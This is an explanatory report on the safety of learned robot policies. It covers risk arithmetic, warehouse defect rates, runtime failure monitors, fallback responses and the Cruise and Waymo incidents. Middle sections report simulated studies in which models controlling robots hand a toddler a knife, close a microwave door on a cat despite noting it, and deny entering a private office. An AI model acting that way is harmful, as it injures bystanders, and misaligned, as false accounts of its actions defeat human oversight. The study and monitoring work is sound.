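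The emergency stop lowers the chance of injury, but only for errors that develop slowly. A mug takes about 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, which is hardly enough time to press a button, and cutting power to the motors would not stop its fall. If an arm moves at one metre per second and the operator takes half a second to react, the arm travels half a metre before it begins to stop. The button is most useful when an arm is slowly crushing something or repeating the same mistake.

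Laboratory objects also tend to be cheap and harmless, like the foam dice in Google's five-month experiment. A real site can reduce some of the risk from the objects it handles, too. At Amazon, a person checks each item and removes liquids before they reach the robot, and the planning software avoids putting heavy items high up.

The reset after each trial shortens the time in which a hazard can hurt anyone. If a researcher sweeps up a broken glass within a minute, almost nobody has a chance to step on it.

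### One dropped mug in three places

Suppose a robot arm drops a ceramic mug in 1% of operations, both in the laboratory and in use. Every number in this table is an assumption, and an injury means a small cut or anything worse.

| | Test bench | Warehouse aisle | Kitchen with a child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per day | 50 | 5,000 | 40 |
| Drops per day | 0.5 | 50 | 0.4 |
| Chance that someone is exposed | 5% | 2% | 30% |
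| Chance of injury if exposed | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Average time between injuries | 4,000 days | 50 days | 167 days |
| A plausible bad injury | A cut finger | A blow to the head from a high shelf | A toddler's deep cut or head injury |

With these numbers, about one drop in 2,500 causes an injury in the warehouse, compared with one in 2,000 on the bench and one in 67 in the kitchen. A single drop is therefore no more dangerous in the warehouse than on the bench, and the warehouse has more injuries only because it has a hundred times as many drops. Measured by the risk per drop, Intertek's claim is right about this kitchen but not this warehouse.

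The best remedy also depends on the place. A gripper that halved the drop rate would double the average time between injuries everywhere. But if the family ran the arm only after the child's bedtime, and an adult checked the floor before morning, exposure in the kitchen might fall from 30% to 3%. The average time between injuries would then rise from 167 days to more than four years. Restricting the hours would not help a warehouse that runs day and night, where a net under the shelf would prevent more injuries. Plastic mugs would remove most of the danger in the kitchen without any change to the robot.

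Such estimates are better for comparing remedies than for predicting injuries. A buyer can measure the drop rate and estimate exposure from a site log, but must rely largely on judgement for the chance of injury. If the true values of both the kitchen's percentages were three times the estimates, the rate would be one injury every 19 days.

Elderly people may be at even greater risk than children. Rachman and colleagues imagine a care home in 2036 where humanoids carry pots of coffee to residents. A dropped pot could scald one resident, and another could slip on the spilled coffee. More than one in four adults aged 65 and over already fall each year, according to *HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

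### A warehouse's defects by the hour

Amazon's record of 100,000 attempts provides real numbers for part of this calculation. In March 2025 its robots stowed an average of 224 items an hour, according to Hudson and colleagues, compared with 243 for people on the same floor. At a success rate of 85.86%, 224 successes take about 261 attempts. If the robot made errors at the same rates as in the full record, and worked the 20 hours a day that Amazon wants from it, the results would be:

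| Outcome | Share of attempts | Per hour | Per 20-hour day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item dropped on the floor | 3.77% | 9.8 | 197 |
| Other fault, such as an item sticking out | 0.82% | 2.1 | 43 |
| Item damaged | 0.24% | 0.64 | 13 |
| All defects | 4.83% | 12.6 | 252 |

Hudson and colleagues write that damage has to be very rare for the system to be commercially viable. A rough calculation suggests that even a damage rate of 0.24% could use up most of what the robot saves. Suppose staff cost $25 an hour, a damaged item costs $15, and each dropped item takes a minute to retrieve. The robot does about 92% as much work as a person, but one person has to feed every three robots, so each robot saves about 0.59 hours of labour per hour. Picking up dropped items takes 0.16 hours, which reduces the saving to about $10.60. Damaged items cost about $9.50, leaving roughly a dollar an hour to pay for the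 robot.

The prices are invented, and the calculation ignores items that people damage, but it shows how an error in one attempt out of 400 can decide whether a robot is worth buying. People do this job more than 14 billion times a year at Amazon, which designed the robot to handle 80% of items. If robots took over that share at the present damage rate, they would damage about 32 million items a year.

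Drops matter more for safety than damage does. Each drop leaves an object on the floor that someone could trip over and that someone has to pick up. If staff had to enter the robot's working area each time, they would do so 197 times a day for each robot.

Since falls caused more than a quarter of the damage, roughly one drop in 60 damaged the item. Most warehouse goods have packaging, so a bare mug dropped on kitchen tiles would break far more often.

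### When the robot moves correctly and does harm

A robot can also do harm while moving exactly as planned, if the model controlling it chooses the wrong action. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested this in December with Anthropic's five latest generally available Claude models. For six everyday scenarios, they compared how the models answered a written hypothetical with what the models did when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situation.

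The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in writing, but with the robot they were much less safe and often failed to understand their surroundings. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs.

Part of the explanation may be that a written scenario already identifies who is exposed to the risk, which is the most important fact. If a question mentions a toddler, the model only needs to have learned that toddlers should not have knives. A robot's model also has to recognise the toddler and the knife in camera images, and connect them with what the robot is about to do.

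Bhamidipaty and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, designed the scenarios to provoke failures and state that the results do not reflect real-world rates, so the knife result does not mean that 30% of such robots would give toddlers knives. Estimating the rate in a household also requires knowing how often a similar situation arises. At a 30% failure rate, a robot that faced the situation once a month would hand over a knife about every three months, while one that faced it once in ten years would do so about every 33 years.

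*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) found the same gap between words and actions. It tested six general-purpose models on 11 laboratory and household tasks, each with a harmless instruction and a danger hidden in the scene. Over 11,480 runs, the share of hazardous actions rose from 14% in chat to 47% with a simulated robot arm, and from 2% to 80% for the worst-affected model. Models with publicly available weights accounted for most of the increase.

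The models mentioned the hazard before acting in 73% of Alt's unsafe runs, so poor perception cannot explain all of them. The models were also about twice as likely to give in to an operator's pushback when controlling a robot as in chat.

*Look Before You Jump In* (2026) tested 12 general-purpose models in 91 hazardous household scenes. In one scene, the model is told to close a microwave while a cat sits in the path of the door. When asked directly, ten of the models judged more than 87% of the hazardous instructions risky, but only two refused in more than 70% of runs when they controlled the robot. Harm was most common when only the image showed the danger. In about half of the harmful runs, the model never mentioned the hazard or the victim.

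The two benchmarks differ in how often the models detected the danger, probably because their tasks differ. It matters to a buyer whether a model misses a danger or detects it and acts anyway. Better cameras or image recognition might help a model that overlooks the cat, but not one that mentions the cat in its output and still closes the door, which needs a separate check that can block the movement.

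*Look Before You Jump In* also tested eight VLAs in the same scenes. They almost never refused, and did little harm only because they could rarely do the tasks. Further training on the tasks made them more harmful. A good safety result for a policy that often fails may therefore not apply to the next version, so a buyer should repeat the safety tests whenever the success rate improves. Even a capable model can complete a job unsafely. ElMallah and colleagues cite an older benchmark in which GPT-4o completed 81.3% of its chores but only 33.8% safely.

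### Injuries on record

All of those results come from simulation. Reports of actual injuries are more direct evidence but are hard to interpret. *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) reported in June 2026 on a kick at a show in China. *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu* (Kowal, 2026), a Polish article on the same incident, describes it as an accident during a martial-arts display that ended well.

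According to Prada, engineers said the robot was working "as intended". If so, the kick was a normal part of a martial-arts display, and the problem was that a child stood within reach. The kick may have come from a preset routine, so the incident is weak evidence about learned policies. But it shows how much harm depends on people's exposure to the robot, because the same kick on an empty stage would have hurt nobody.

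Official records can be just as uninformative about software. The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm* is a register entry based on one document from OSHA, the US workplace safety agency. In February 2019 an employee who was troubleshooting a laser entered a machine and closed its interlocked door, and the robotic arm ruptured the employee's intestines. An interlock normally keeps a machine from running while the door is open, so closing the door from inside may have removed that protection. The description omits what kind of program controlled the arm, so someone counting injuries from learned robots could not tell from it whether to include this one.

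Many incidents never reach such a register. US employers have to notify OSHA when a worder dies, is hospitalised, or loses a limb or an eye, but they don't have to report near misses. The rule also doesn't cover people who aren't workers, such as a child at a show or a resident at home. For incidents known only from the news, the Machine Record requires two independent sources, which excludes rumours but probably also many minor injuries. Robotaxi companies face stricter rules on reporting crashes.

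Even a complete list would not give an injury rate without the number of hours the robots worked, and even the sales figures for humanoids vary widely. A buyer should therefore ask the supplier for its own record of injuries and near misses, together with the operating hours. At 95% confidence, no injuries in 10,000 hours is compatible with a rate as high as one in about 3,300 hours, or one every 14 months for a robot that works eight hours a day.

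### Harm that builds up slowly

Some errors cause harm only much later. At Amazon, for example, an item left sticking out of its compartment may do nothing until the shelving moves. If a robot made 2.1 such errors an hour and each went uncorrected for a day, about 50 would be outstanding at any time. If somebody corrected each one within a minute, as in a laboratory, there would almost always be none.

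Delay can also make a single error much worse. HomeLoop, the simulated home built by ElMallah and colleagues, includes a burst hose that releases 40 litres of water a minute. If a robot knocked such a hose loose in a laboratory and a researcher closed the valve after a minute, 40 litres would spill, compared with more than 19,000 in a house that stayed empty for eight hours.

In other cases the damage jumps at a certain moment. A pan of oil in HomeLoop catches fire 170 seconds after the smoke alarm goes off. Switching off the stove before then prevents the fire, but afterwards the pan keeps burning even with the stove off. A test that pauses the simulation while the model calculates its next action won't show whether the model is too slow to prevent the fire. ElMallah and colleagues describe an earlier benchmark in which GPT-4 was the strongest model when fires and floods paused during its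 calculations. When the hazards kept spreading, GPT-4 did worse on average than a program with fixed rules.

As people come to trust a robot, they can become more exposed to its failures even if the robot hasn't changed. Parents who keep a toddler out of the kitchen in the first week may stop doing so after three months without a broken mug. They may trust a robot even sooner if its model talks sensibly about safety, although the Claude study shows that good written answers are little guarantee of safe behaviour.

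People also cannot rely on a robot's account of what it did. In another of the study's scenarios, Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100 runs, despite knowing or suspecting that it had. Like the knife result, this comes from a scenario meant to provoke failures, but it is still a good reason to keep camera recordings and movement logs that do not depend on the model's description.

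Staff who supervise robots can also become less attentive as the robots improve. An attendant who has to step in every two minutes, as in Tommoro's tests, has little chance to look away, but one whose robot needs help twice a week may do other work. During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth found that people watching for rare signals missed more of them after about half an hour.

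A more reliable robot can therefore lead to more accidents. Suppose a robot makes a dangerous error every 100 hours and the attendant catches 90% of them in time, so one gets through every 1,000 hours. If a new policy makes a dangerous error only every 500 hours, but the bored attendant now catches just 40%, one gets through about every 830 hours. These figures are invented, but an operator can measure the real ones. A supervisor could occasionally plant a harmless fault, such as a box placed on the wrong shelf, and record how many the attendant notices and how long it takes.

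## Detecting trouble while the robot is running

A runtime monitor is a program that tracks a robot as it works and raises an alarm when failure looks likely, so that the robot can stop, change course or call someone. It avoids the lapses in attention that human attendants develop as a robot improves, but it helps only if its alarms are usually right and come early enough to act on.

### What a monitor can watch

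Many monitors check for unusual inputs. They learn what camera images, or the policy's internal summary of them, look like in successful trials, and raise an alarm when a new image differs too much from those. On the cup arm, such a monitor could catch a fogged lens. It would probably miss a familiar cup slipping from the gripper, and it would raise a false alarm whenever the arm handled an unfamiliar glass well.

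Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested failure monitors for the robot policy π0.5 on 12 sets of altered simulated tasks. They scored each monitor by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed trial gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The better of two detectors of unusual inputs scored 0.968 on one set and 0.542 on another. It scored 0.948, the best of five methods, on a physical arm trained with a green cup and tested with a black one. Lee and Har suggest that an unfamiliar image may be a better sign of failure when the robot has only one task. Their own method measures how much planned movements differ between slightly altered copies of the policy. It averaged 0.866 in simulation and scored 0.862 with the black cup.

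Other monitors check whether successive plans agree. This can catch an arm that keeps switching between two cups, but not one that puts a cup in the sink by mistake while its plans stay consistent. *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) reports three common patterns in failed trials: repeated attempts at the same grasp, near standstill, and large movements that achieve nothing. Repeated grasps also produce similar plans, so a consistency check would tend to miss them. The usual pattern varied by policy. π0 mostly repeated its grasps, π0-FAST made large, ineffective movements and OpenVLA stalled, so a monitor that suits one policy may not suit its replacement.

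A monitor can also use the policy's internal activity, or have a vision-language model judge the robot's progress from video. Force and position sensors give more direct evidence of contact and movement, though experience with Amazon's stowing robot showed that force is a poor guide with soft items. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) included a very simple monitor that measures the time since the gripper last moved more than a centimetre. *PREFAIL* (Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues, 2026) studied robots that carry parts on a support without gripping them, and predicted failures from how each part moved relative to the support.

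| What the monitor watches | Likely to catch | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual inputs | Fogged lens, unfamiliar object | Slips and misplacements in a familiar scene |
| Agreement between plans | Wavering, erratic movement | Standstill, repeated grasps, confident mistakes |
| Internal activity | Failures similar to those in its training data | New kinds of failure |
| Progress on video | Standstill, repeated grasps, wrong destination | Fast errors, small defects |
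| Force and position | Empty gripper, collision, standstill | Slips of soft objects, a good grasp of the wrong object |

None of these would reliably catch a hairline crack in a cup, so a monitor does not replace inspections for silent defects.

### Sentinel

Sentinel, a 2024 monitor that Agia presents again in the thesis, combines two of these signals. If a policy plans 16 movements but carries out only eight before planning again, the last eight movements of the old plan and the first eight of the new one cover the same moments, so they should roughly agree.

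A policy's plans vary at random, so comparing just two would be misleading. Sentinel instead draws many plans at each step and compares them statistically with those from the previous step. The difference is close to zero if half the plans go left and half go right both times, but large if nearly all went left before and nearly all go right now. Sentinel adds up these differences over the trial, so slight but persistent jitter also counts. It raises an alarm when the total passes a limit that 95% of known successful trials stay below.

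In a simulated task where two robots closed a box, this statistical comparison detected 99% of failures and raised false alarms in 6% of successful trials. When the boxes had unfamiliar sizes, it raised false alarms in 7% of successful trials, compared with 73% for a simpler version that did not compare whole distributions.

The comparison did much worse on failures without erratic movement, such as stalling, and caught only 44% of them. Sentinel therefore also sends the video so far to a vision-language model, along with the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. The time limit helps the model tell a slow robot from a stuck one. When GPT-4o received only a single image instead of the video, it raised a false alarm in every successful box trial. Using both the comparison and the model, Sentinel detected 93% of the failures without erratic movement, and the false-alarm rate rose by 7 percentage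 points. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer, which is fast enough to catch a stalled arm but far too slow to prevent a collision.

On a physical robot that pushed a chair, the plan comparison detected eight of ten failures, the video check nine, and the two together all ten. The combination raised one false alarm in ten successful trials. With so few trials, its true detection rate could be as low as 69% and its false-alarm rate as high as 45%. Agia notes that Sentinel is meant to detect failures as they happen, not predict them.

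### SAFE and its alarm limit

*SAFE* (2025) describes a monitor that uses the policy's internal activity, the numbers its network computes just before it outputs movements. The researchers ran several VLAs on a range of tasks and labelled each trial a success or a failure. They then trained a small second network to turn the numbers at each moment into one score, which should be high in failed trials and low in successful ones. In one trial, the internal activity looked normal until the robot dropped a pot, then came to resemble the activity typical of failures on other tasks.

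Failures on different tasks looked alike inside the robot's model, so the score also worked on tasks it had not been trained on. Its average ROC-AUC on those tasks was 0.78, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative. On tasks it had been trained on, its lead was only about 0.01.

The monitor then needs a limit for the score. A constant limit would work badly for one version of SAFE, which adds up its scores over the trial, so that even a successful trial's total keeps rising. The limit therefore changes over time:

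alarm limit at time t = average score of successful trials at time t + margin at time t

Successful trials determine the margin. If the operator accepts false alarms in 5% of successful trials, the margin has to be wide enough that the score stays below the limit from start to finish in about 95% of them. While the robot runs, the monitor calculates a score at each moment and raises an alarm the first time the score crosses the limit.

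The method for choosing the margin is called conformal prediction, and a simpler version with a constant limit shows why it works. Suppose a robot completes 19 successful trials, and the limit is set at the highest score reached in any of them. If the robot completes another successful trial under the same conditions, each of the 20 trials is equally likely to have the highest score, so the new one has a 1 in 20 (5%) chance of exceeding the limit.

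This argument holds even for a score that cannot detect failures, because it covers only false alarms. The 5% is also an average over all the sets of 19 trials that one might record. About one set in 20 would give a limit so low that the real false-alarm rate is 15% or more.

### When use differs from the calibration trials

The 1 in 20 chance depends on the new trial being exchangeable with the calibration trials, meaning that any order of the 20 trials is equally likely. A crooked camera or a delivery of wet glasses breaks this assumption, because every trial under the new conditions may score higher than the calibration trials.

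In Agia's box-closing test, three detectors that looked for unusual inputs had limits intended to give 5% false alarms. They raised false alarms in 2% to 5% of successful trials with ordinary boxes and in 100% with unfamiliar sizes. The false alarm rate for Sentinel's plan comparison rose only from 6% to 7%. New conditions can also cause missed failures, if failing trials get lower scores than before and stay below the limit.

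In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tried to make the calibration trials more like real use by rerunning the policy with distracting objects added or the instruction reworded. They used the new trials both to train SAFE's score and to set its limit, then tested the monitor under larger changes, including new tasks, clutter and different lighting. On a physical arm controlled by π0, the monitor's F1 score rose from 0.41 to 0.54, still below the 0.73 that a rule always predicting failure would have scored.

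F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are real, with recall, the share of failures that the monitor detects:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A rule that always predicts failure has a recall of 1, and its precision equals the share of trials that fail. About 58% of trials failed in this test, so the rule's F1 score is 0.73. If only 1% had failed, its score would be 0.02. The 0.73 therefore mostly reflects how often π0 failed, and a monitor that stopped every trial would be useless.

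Even so, an average F1 of 0.54 is weak. It covers nine settings with intended false-alarm rates from 10% to 90%, most of which few operators would accept. At an intended rate of 5%, F1 rose from 0.15 to 0.24, which corresponds to detecting roughly one failure in seven. The results were better for π0-FAST on the physical arm, where average F1 rose from 0.75 to 0.81, above the 0.77 that a detector would score by always predicting failure.

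The ROC-AUC figures in *SAFECAST* cannot be compared with SAFE's 0.78 or with the usual chance level of 0.5. ROC-AUC normally covers every possible alarm threshold, from one that never raises an alarm to one that always does, but *SAFECAST* counts only the area covered by its nine settings. Always predicting failure covers no area, so it scored 0. The figures for π0 on the physical arm, which rose from 0.26 to 0.38, therefore do not show that detection was worse than chance. Even within the study, a method can score higher partly because its settings cover a wider range of false-alarm rates.

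Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that altered trials do not restore the conformal guarantee under arbitrary changes. Adding more kinds of alteration did not reliably help, and pooling all of them generally worked less well than using only distracting objects and reworded instructions. A buyer could choose alterations based on the site log, then remeasure the false-alarm rate on site.

### Newer detectors

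SAFE's training labels every moment of a failed trial as a failure, including a good reach before the cup slips. Ma and colleagues marked the moment when things went wrong in a small share of the training trials, and used patterns in the planned movements as rough labels for others. With π0 on new tasks, their detector picked out failing moments with a ROC-AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.77 for SAFE. With OpenVLA, the same detector was no better than chance at separating failed from successful trials on new tasks. One likely reason is that OpenVLA outputs one movement at a time, so the detector has no overlapping plans to compare.

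Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, trained the score without marking moments by hand. They trained it so that its highest value in a failed trial would exceed its highest value in a successful one. On a physical arm doing new tasks, their method's balanced accuracy was 91% on one group of tasks and 97% on another, compared with 80% and 88% for SAFE. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successful trials without a false alarm, so random guessing would give 50%.

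The detector took a thousandth of a second per step. A vision-language model that judged the video took 2.3 seconds and was less accurate in simulation, at 71% against the detector's 84%. That model had only 8 billion parameters, so a stronger one may judge better, though probably not as fast.

*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) added a forecast of what the camera will see after the proposed movements. The monitor makes this forecast in compressed form and scores it before the robot moves. Combined with a check of the current image, it averaged 80% balanced accuracy on three physical tasks, from 71% for folding cloth to 90% for stacking plates. The forecast added 14 milliseconds to the policy's usual 67. Sentinel's plan comparison brought the total to 224 milliseconds, because the policy had to produce several plans each time.

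### Why most alarms can be false

Most of these tests used policies that failed in a third to a half of trials, or more. A robot fit for use should fail far less often, so a much larger share of the same monitor's alarms would be false. Suppose 1% of trials fail, and a monitor detects 90% of failures and raises false alarms in 5% of successful trials. In 10,000 trials, it would detect 90 of the 100 failures and raise 495 false alarms in the 9,900 successful trials. Only 90 of its 585 alarms, or about 15%, would be real.

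The same monitor looks very different at other failure rates:

| Share of trials that fail | Alarms per 1,000 trials | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 95% |
| 10% | 135 | 67% |
| 1% | 59 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 51 | 2% |

A supplier who tests the monitor on a policy that fails half the time could truthfully report that 95% of alarms were real. Improving the policy makes each alarm less likely to be real, because failures become rarer while false alarms stay about as common. Even with the 97% balanced accuracy from the physical arm, only about a quarter of alarms would be real at a 1% failure rate, if the monitor were equally accurate on failures and successes.

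At 1,000 trials a day, the monitor in the example would raise about 59 alarms per arm. If each takes a minute to check, one person in charge of ten arms would spend almost ten hours a day checking them. Five out of six alarms would be false, so that person would probably start to dismiss them without looking. If they dismissed half at random, the share of failures that anyone acted on would fall from 90% to 45%.

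If 1% of trials fail, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.9% for half the alarms to be real. A conformal limit that strict needs at least 109 successful calibration trials, because a new successful trial has a 1 in 110 chance of scoring above the highest of 109. Buyers should also ask whether a supplier's false-alarm rate is per trial or per check, because a rate of 0.1% per check becomes about 10% per trial if the monitor makes 100 independent checks.

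Another option is to run a slower second check on each alarm before calling a person. If that check confirmed 90% of real alarms and 10% of false ones, 62% of the confirmed alarms would be real, and the system would still detect 81% of failures. This assumes that the two checks make independent mistakes, which is doubtful if both rely on the same camera. Sentinel instead raises an alarm if either of its checks does, which catches more failures but also raises more false alarms.

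Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated how many false alarms a monitor can raise before it costs more than it saves. They assumed that each alarm stops the trial and resets the scene for a new attempt:

highest worthwhile false-alarm rate = (failures ÷ successes) × (cost saved per failure ÷ cost of a needless stop)

In the main simulated tests, even an ideal detector that recognised every failure immediately would have been worth using only if it raised false alarms in no more than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful trials. No real monitor did better than having no monitor in any of 15 comparisons, although conventional accuracy and timing measures favoured the monitors in 61 of 75 comparisons.

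One policy in these tests failed in about 14% of trials. If it had failed in only 1%, with similar running and reset times, the limit on false alarms would be roughly 0.2%. However, the calculation counts only running time and resets, and in every failed trial the robot ran out of time. If a failing robot could drop a pot of hot coffee on someone, it would be worth accepting many more false alarms.

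### Early enough to act on

An alarm also has to leave time for a response:

time to spare = time until harm − detection delay − computing time − response time

If a glass starts to slip and will fall 1.5 seconds later, a video check that takes 2.3 seconds would finish after the glass had hit the floor. A detector that takes a thousandth of a second could let the arm lower the glass automatically, provided the slip shows up in the policy's internal activity soon enough. For the pan of oil that catches fire 170 seconds after the smoke alarm goes off, even a check that takes 14 seconds would be fast enough.

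Researchers disagree about how much warning to expect. *AEGIS* (2026) describes failure in long tasks as a "slow spiral" that can be detected in the policy's internal activity well before the crash. This fits Intertek's claim about gradual decline better than Agia's warning about abrupt failures. Ma and colleagues found that their alarms, at the most accurate setting, came on average slightly before the failure began. That is encouraging, but such an average can include some alarms that came much too early and others that came too late.

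Detectors that raise alarms earlier usually make more mistakes. In Liu and colleagues' tests with π0, the earliest detector raised its alarms 16% of the way through a failed trial on average, but its balanced accuracy was 53%, barely better than chance. With OpenVLA, the most accurate detector had a balanced accuracy of 81%, but its alarms came 81% of the way through on average, counting missed failures as alarms at the very end.

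Some apparent early warnings merely measure elapsed time. In many benchmarks, a successful trial ends when the task is done, while a failed one runs until the time limit, so any score that rises with time will separate the two. *EgoOddball* (2026) cites a test in which a plain step counter achieved a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.000. In the same work, a progress monitor's score fell from 0.979 to 0.637 when it was limited to early evidence. A buyer should ask for results that compare the same early part of every trial, and for the number of seconds between each alarm and the last moment when someone could have prevented the failure. Shangguan and colleagues built a dataset that marks this moment for their carrying tasks.

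Sometimes there is no moment when intervening would rescue the attempt. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues restarted 66 failed simulated trials from many saved points, and either let the policy continue or made the arm back away first. In 34 trials, at least one point offered a reasonable chance of success, which they set at 50%. In the other 32, neither response was likely to rescue the attempt from any point tested, so even a perfectly timed alarm could only have saved time.

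## Choosing what the robot does when it cannot continue

An alarm helps only if the robot can then do something safer than carrying on. A fallback is what a robot does when it cannot safely continue its task. On a laboratory bench, the usual fallback is to cut the power. Brakes then hold the arm in place, and a researcher checks it.

This works because the arm is bolted down and nobody needs the space it occupies. Even on the bench, though, a gripper that needs power or compressed air to stay closed will drop its load, and if the arm has come down on someone's hand, the locked brakes will keep the hand trapped. Elsewhere, cutting the power can be the most dangerous choice. A two-legged robot falls over, because only its motors keep it upright, and a car that stops in a lane may block an ambulance.

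An early model from Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit, depended on an external safety controller and fell when communication failed, according to the company's *Built for the Real World*. Agility later put a safety controller on board and added a category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered until the robot has halted under control, whereas a category 0 stop cuts the power at once. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that this lets Digit stop without toppling. But a category 1 stop needs the motors and balance control to work for a little longer, and the fault that triggered the stop may be in one of them.

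### Six possible responses

The responses below run from the least disruptive to the most. That is not an order of safety.

| Response | What must still work | Advantage | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Sensors, policy, brakes | Work continues, and half the speed means a quarter of the impact energy | The robot makes the same mistake slowly, or obstructs traffic |
| Retry | Detection of the failure; a scene that is still intact | Often corrects a chance error without help | The cause is still there, so the robot fails again |
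| Put the object down | Arm, gripper, knowledge of a free surface | Leaves nothing to drop | The surface is occupied, hot or too close to an edge |
| Retreat | Motors, position sensors, a clear way back | Takes the robot away from people and traffic | The robot hits or drags something it did not detect |
| Ask a remote person | Connection, camera images, a free attendant, a safe way to wait | Brings human judgement to an unfamiliar situation | Delay, lost connection, a long queue |
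| Stop | Brakes, stability, a harmless place to stand | Needs the least from the software | Falls, dropped loads, blocked roads and exits |

The right response depends on what has failed, so a robot with the same fallback for every alarm will sometimes make things worse. Suppose the cup arm is holding a glass above a stone floor when its lens fogs up. A retry is a poor choice because it needs the camera, but the arm could still return the glass to the counter by using its joint angles to retrace its path. It should move slowly and stop at the slightest resistance, because somebody may have put a hand on the counter. If a joint sensor has failed instead, retracing the path could smash the glass, so holding still is better.

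If all the demonstrations ran at normal speed, slowing the robot down may take a learned policy into states that the training data did not cover. The tester should therefore measure the success rate at reduced speed too.

In *ROSA*, Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026) describe software for factories where many robots share a pool of servers. The operator sets in advance what each robot does after a safety warning, a late reply from a model or a failed task. The options include stopping, returning to a default safe state, resending the request, retrying and calling a person. Basic control and emergency stopping run on the robot itself so that they still work when the network is down.

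Jiang and colleagues give the example of a safety model that runs twice a second and must respond within half a second. If a hazard appears just after one check, up to half a second passes before the next, and the response may take another half second. A robot moving at one metre per second could therefore travel a metre before it began to stop. They intend such models to work alongside faster safety mechanisms on the robot.

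### Moving too soon: the Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events that followed, using investigation reports that Cruise had commissioned.

| Seconds from impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −0.3 | The car's software correctly classified the pedestrian for the last time |
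| 0 | The car hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), and its collision detector registered a side impact |
| 0.23 | A front wheel ran over her |
| 1.78 | The car came to a stop |
| 1.83 | The car began to pull over, with the pedestrian underneath |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connected while the car was still moving |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggered a restricted driving mode |
| 8.8 | The car stopped for good |

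The car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. Cruise gave the same distance in its statement on the investigation. Fortune (2024) reported that the dragging severely injured her.

The car's fallback was to pull over and reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition, though Koopman points out that the term means only a stable, stopped state and does not guarantee the lowest risk. Leaving the lane is sensible after a light side impact, but it was about the worst thing the car could have done with a person under it. The technical investigation identified no hardware or software failure, so the problem was that pulling over was safe only if the car had classified the collision correctly.

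A simple rule shows how sure the software should have been. Moving is better than waiting only if:

chance that someone is under the car < harm from waiting ÷ harm from dragging a person

If dragging a person is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a minute, the car should move only when the chance of dragging someone is below 1 in 10,000. A car that had lost track of a pedestrian just before a collision could not be nearly that sure. Koopman recommends that after a collision the car wait briefly for remote assistance, and not move until it is clear where everyone nearby is, including anyone underneath.

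The pedestrian's body resisted the car's motion, a wheel slipped, and the software responded to the slip by stopping the car, which ended the dragging. Without this check, the car might have gone on for up to 100 feet. The check was crude and took seconds to work, but it did not require the software to recognise a person or depend on the mistaken diagnosis.

Koopman suggests that Cruise may have chosen a quick pullover partly because it was criticized when its cars got stranded and blocked traffic. A developer who fixes the blocked traffic can easily make unsafe pullovers more likely, and vice versa.

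### Waiting in the road: the San Francisco power cut

Waymo's cars had the opposite problem in December 2025, when the power cut produced more requests for confirmation than staff could answer promptly. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo announced shortly after 7 p.m. that Saturday that it was suspending rides (Mission Local, 2025). It directed the cars to pull over and park, then returned them to depots in waves. The fleet was back on the roads on Sunday afternoon (Mission Local, 2025).

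Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* distinguishes cars that keep driving safely or reach a safe stop while they wait for help from cars that pause in an active lane where a human driver would not. Smith argues that the second kind may not deserve to be called level 4, the industry's label for cars that need no human driver as a backup within their operating conditions. The distinction is useful for other robots too, because waiting for help is itself a fallback and has to be safe for as long as the wait might last.

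An example with invented numbers shows how long that can be. Suppose 20 attendants look after 1,000 cars and need half a minute per request, so they can answer 40 requests a minute. Normally each car asks once every 100 minutes. That makes 10 requests a minute, and hardly any car has to wait. Then a power cut makes every car ask after each 10 minutes of driving. The queue grows until so many cars are stuck in it that the rest send only 40 requests a minute:

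average wait = cars ÷ requests answered per minute − driving time between requests

Each car waits 1,000 ÷ 40 − 10 = 15 minutes, including the time an attendant takes to answer, and about 600 of the 1,000 cars are standing still at any moment. Doubling the staff would cut the wait to 2.5 minutes and the number of stopped cars to 200. If each car instead asked only once every 50 minutes, the original 20 attendants could keep up.

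Waymo's main remedy was of the latter kind. It had introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment. After the power cut, it began giving its cars information about outages so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should shorten the queue, but whether it is safe depends on how often staff had been stopping cars from making mistakes, and Waymo's account gives no figure for that.

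A backlog may not explain every stalled car. Smith speculates that the cars may have lost their wireless connections, or may have rejected whatever the remote staff recommended. He also suspects that companies manage queues badly. Answering the oldest request first, for example, is a poor rule if the newest one comes from a car that is blocking ten others.

Even without a queue, remote help can be too slow to prevent harm. Cruise's staff connected within five seconds, but the car had started dragging the pedestrian about three seconds earlier. A remote person can decide whether a stopped car should move, but cannot react fast enough to catch a falling glass.

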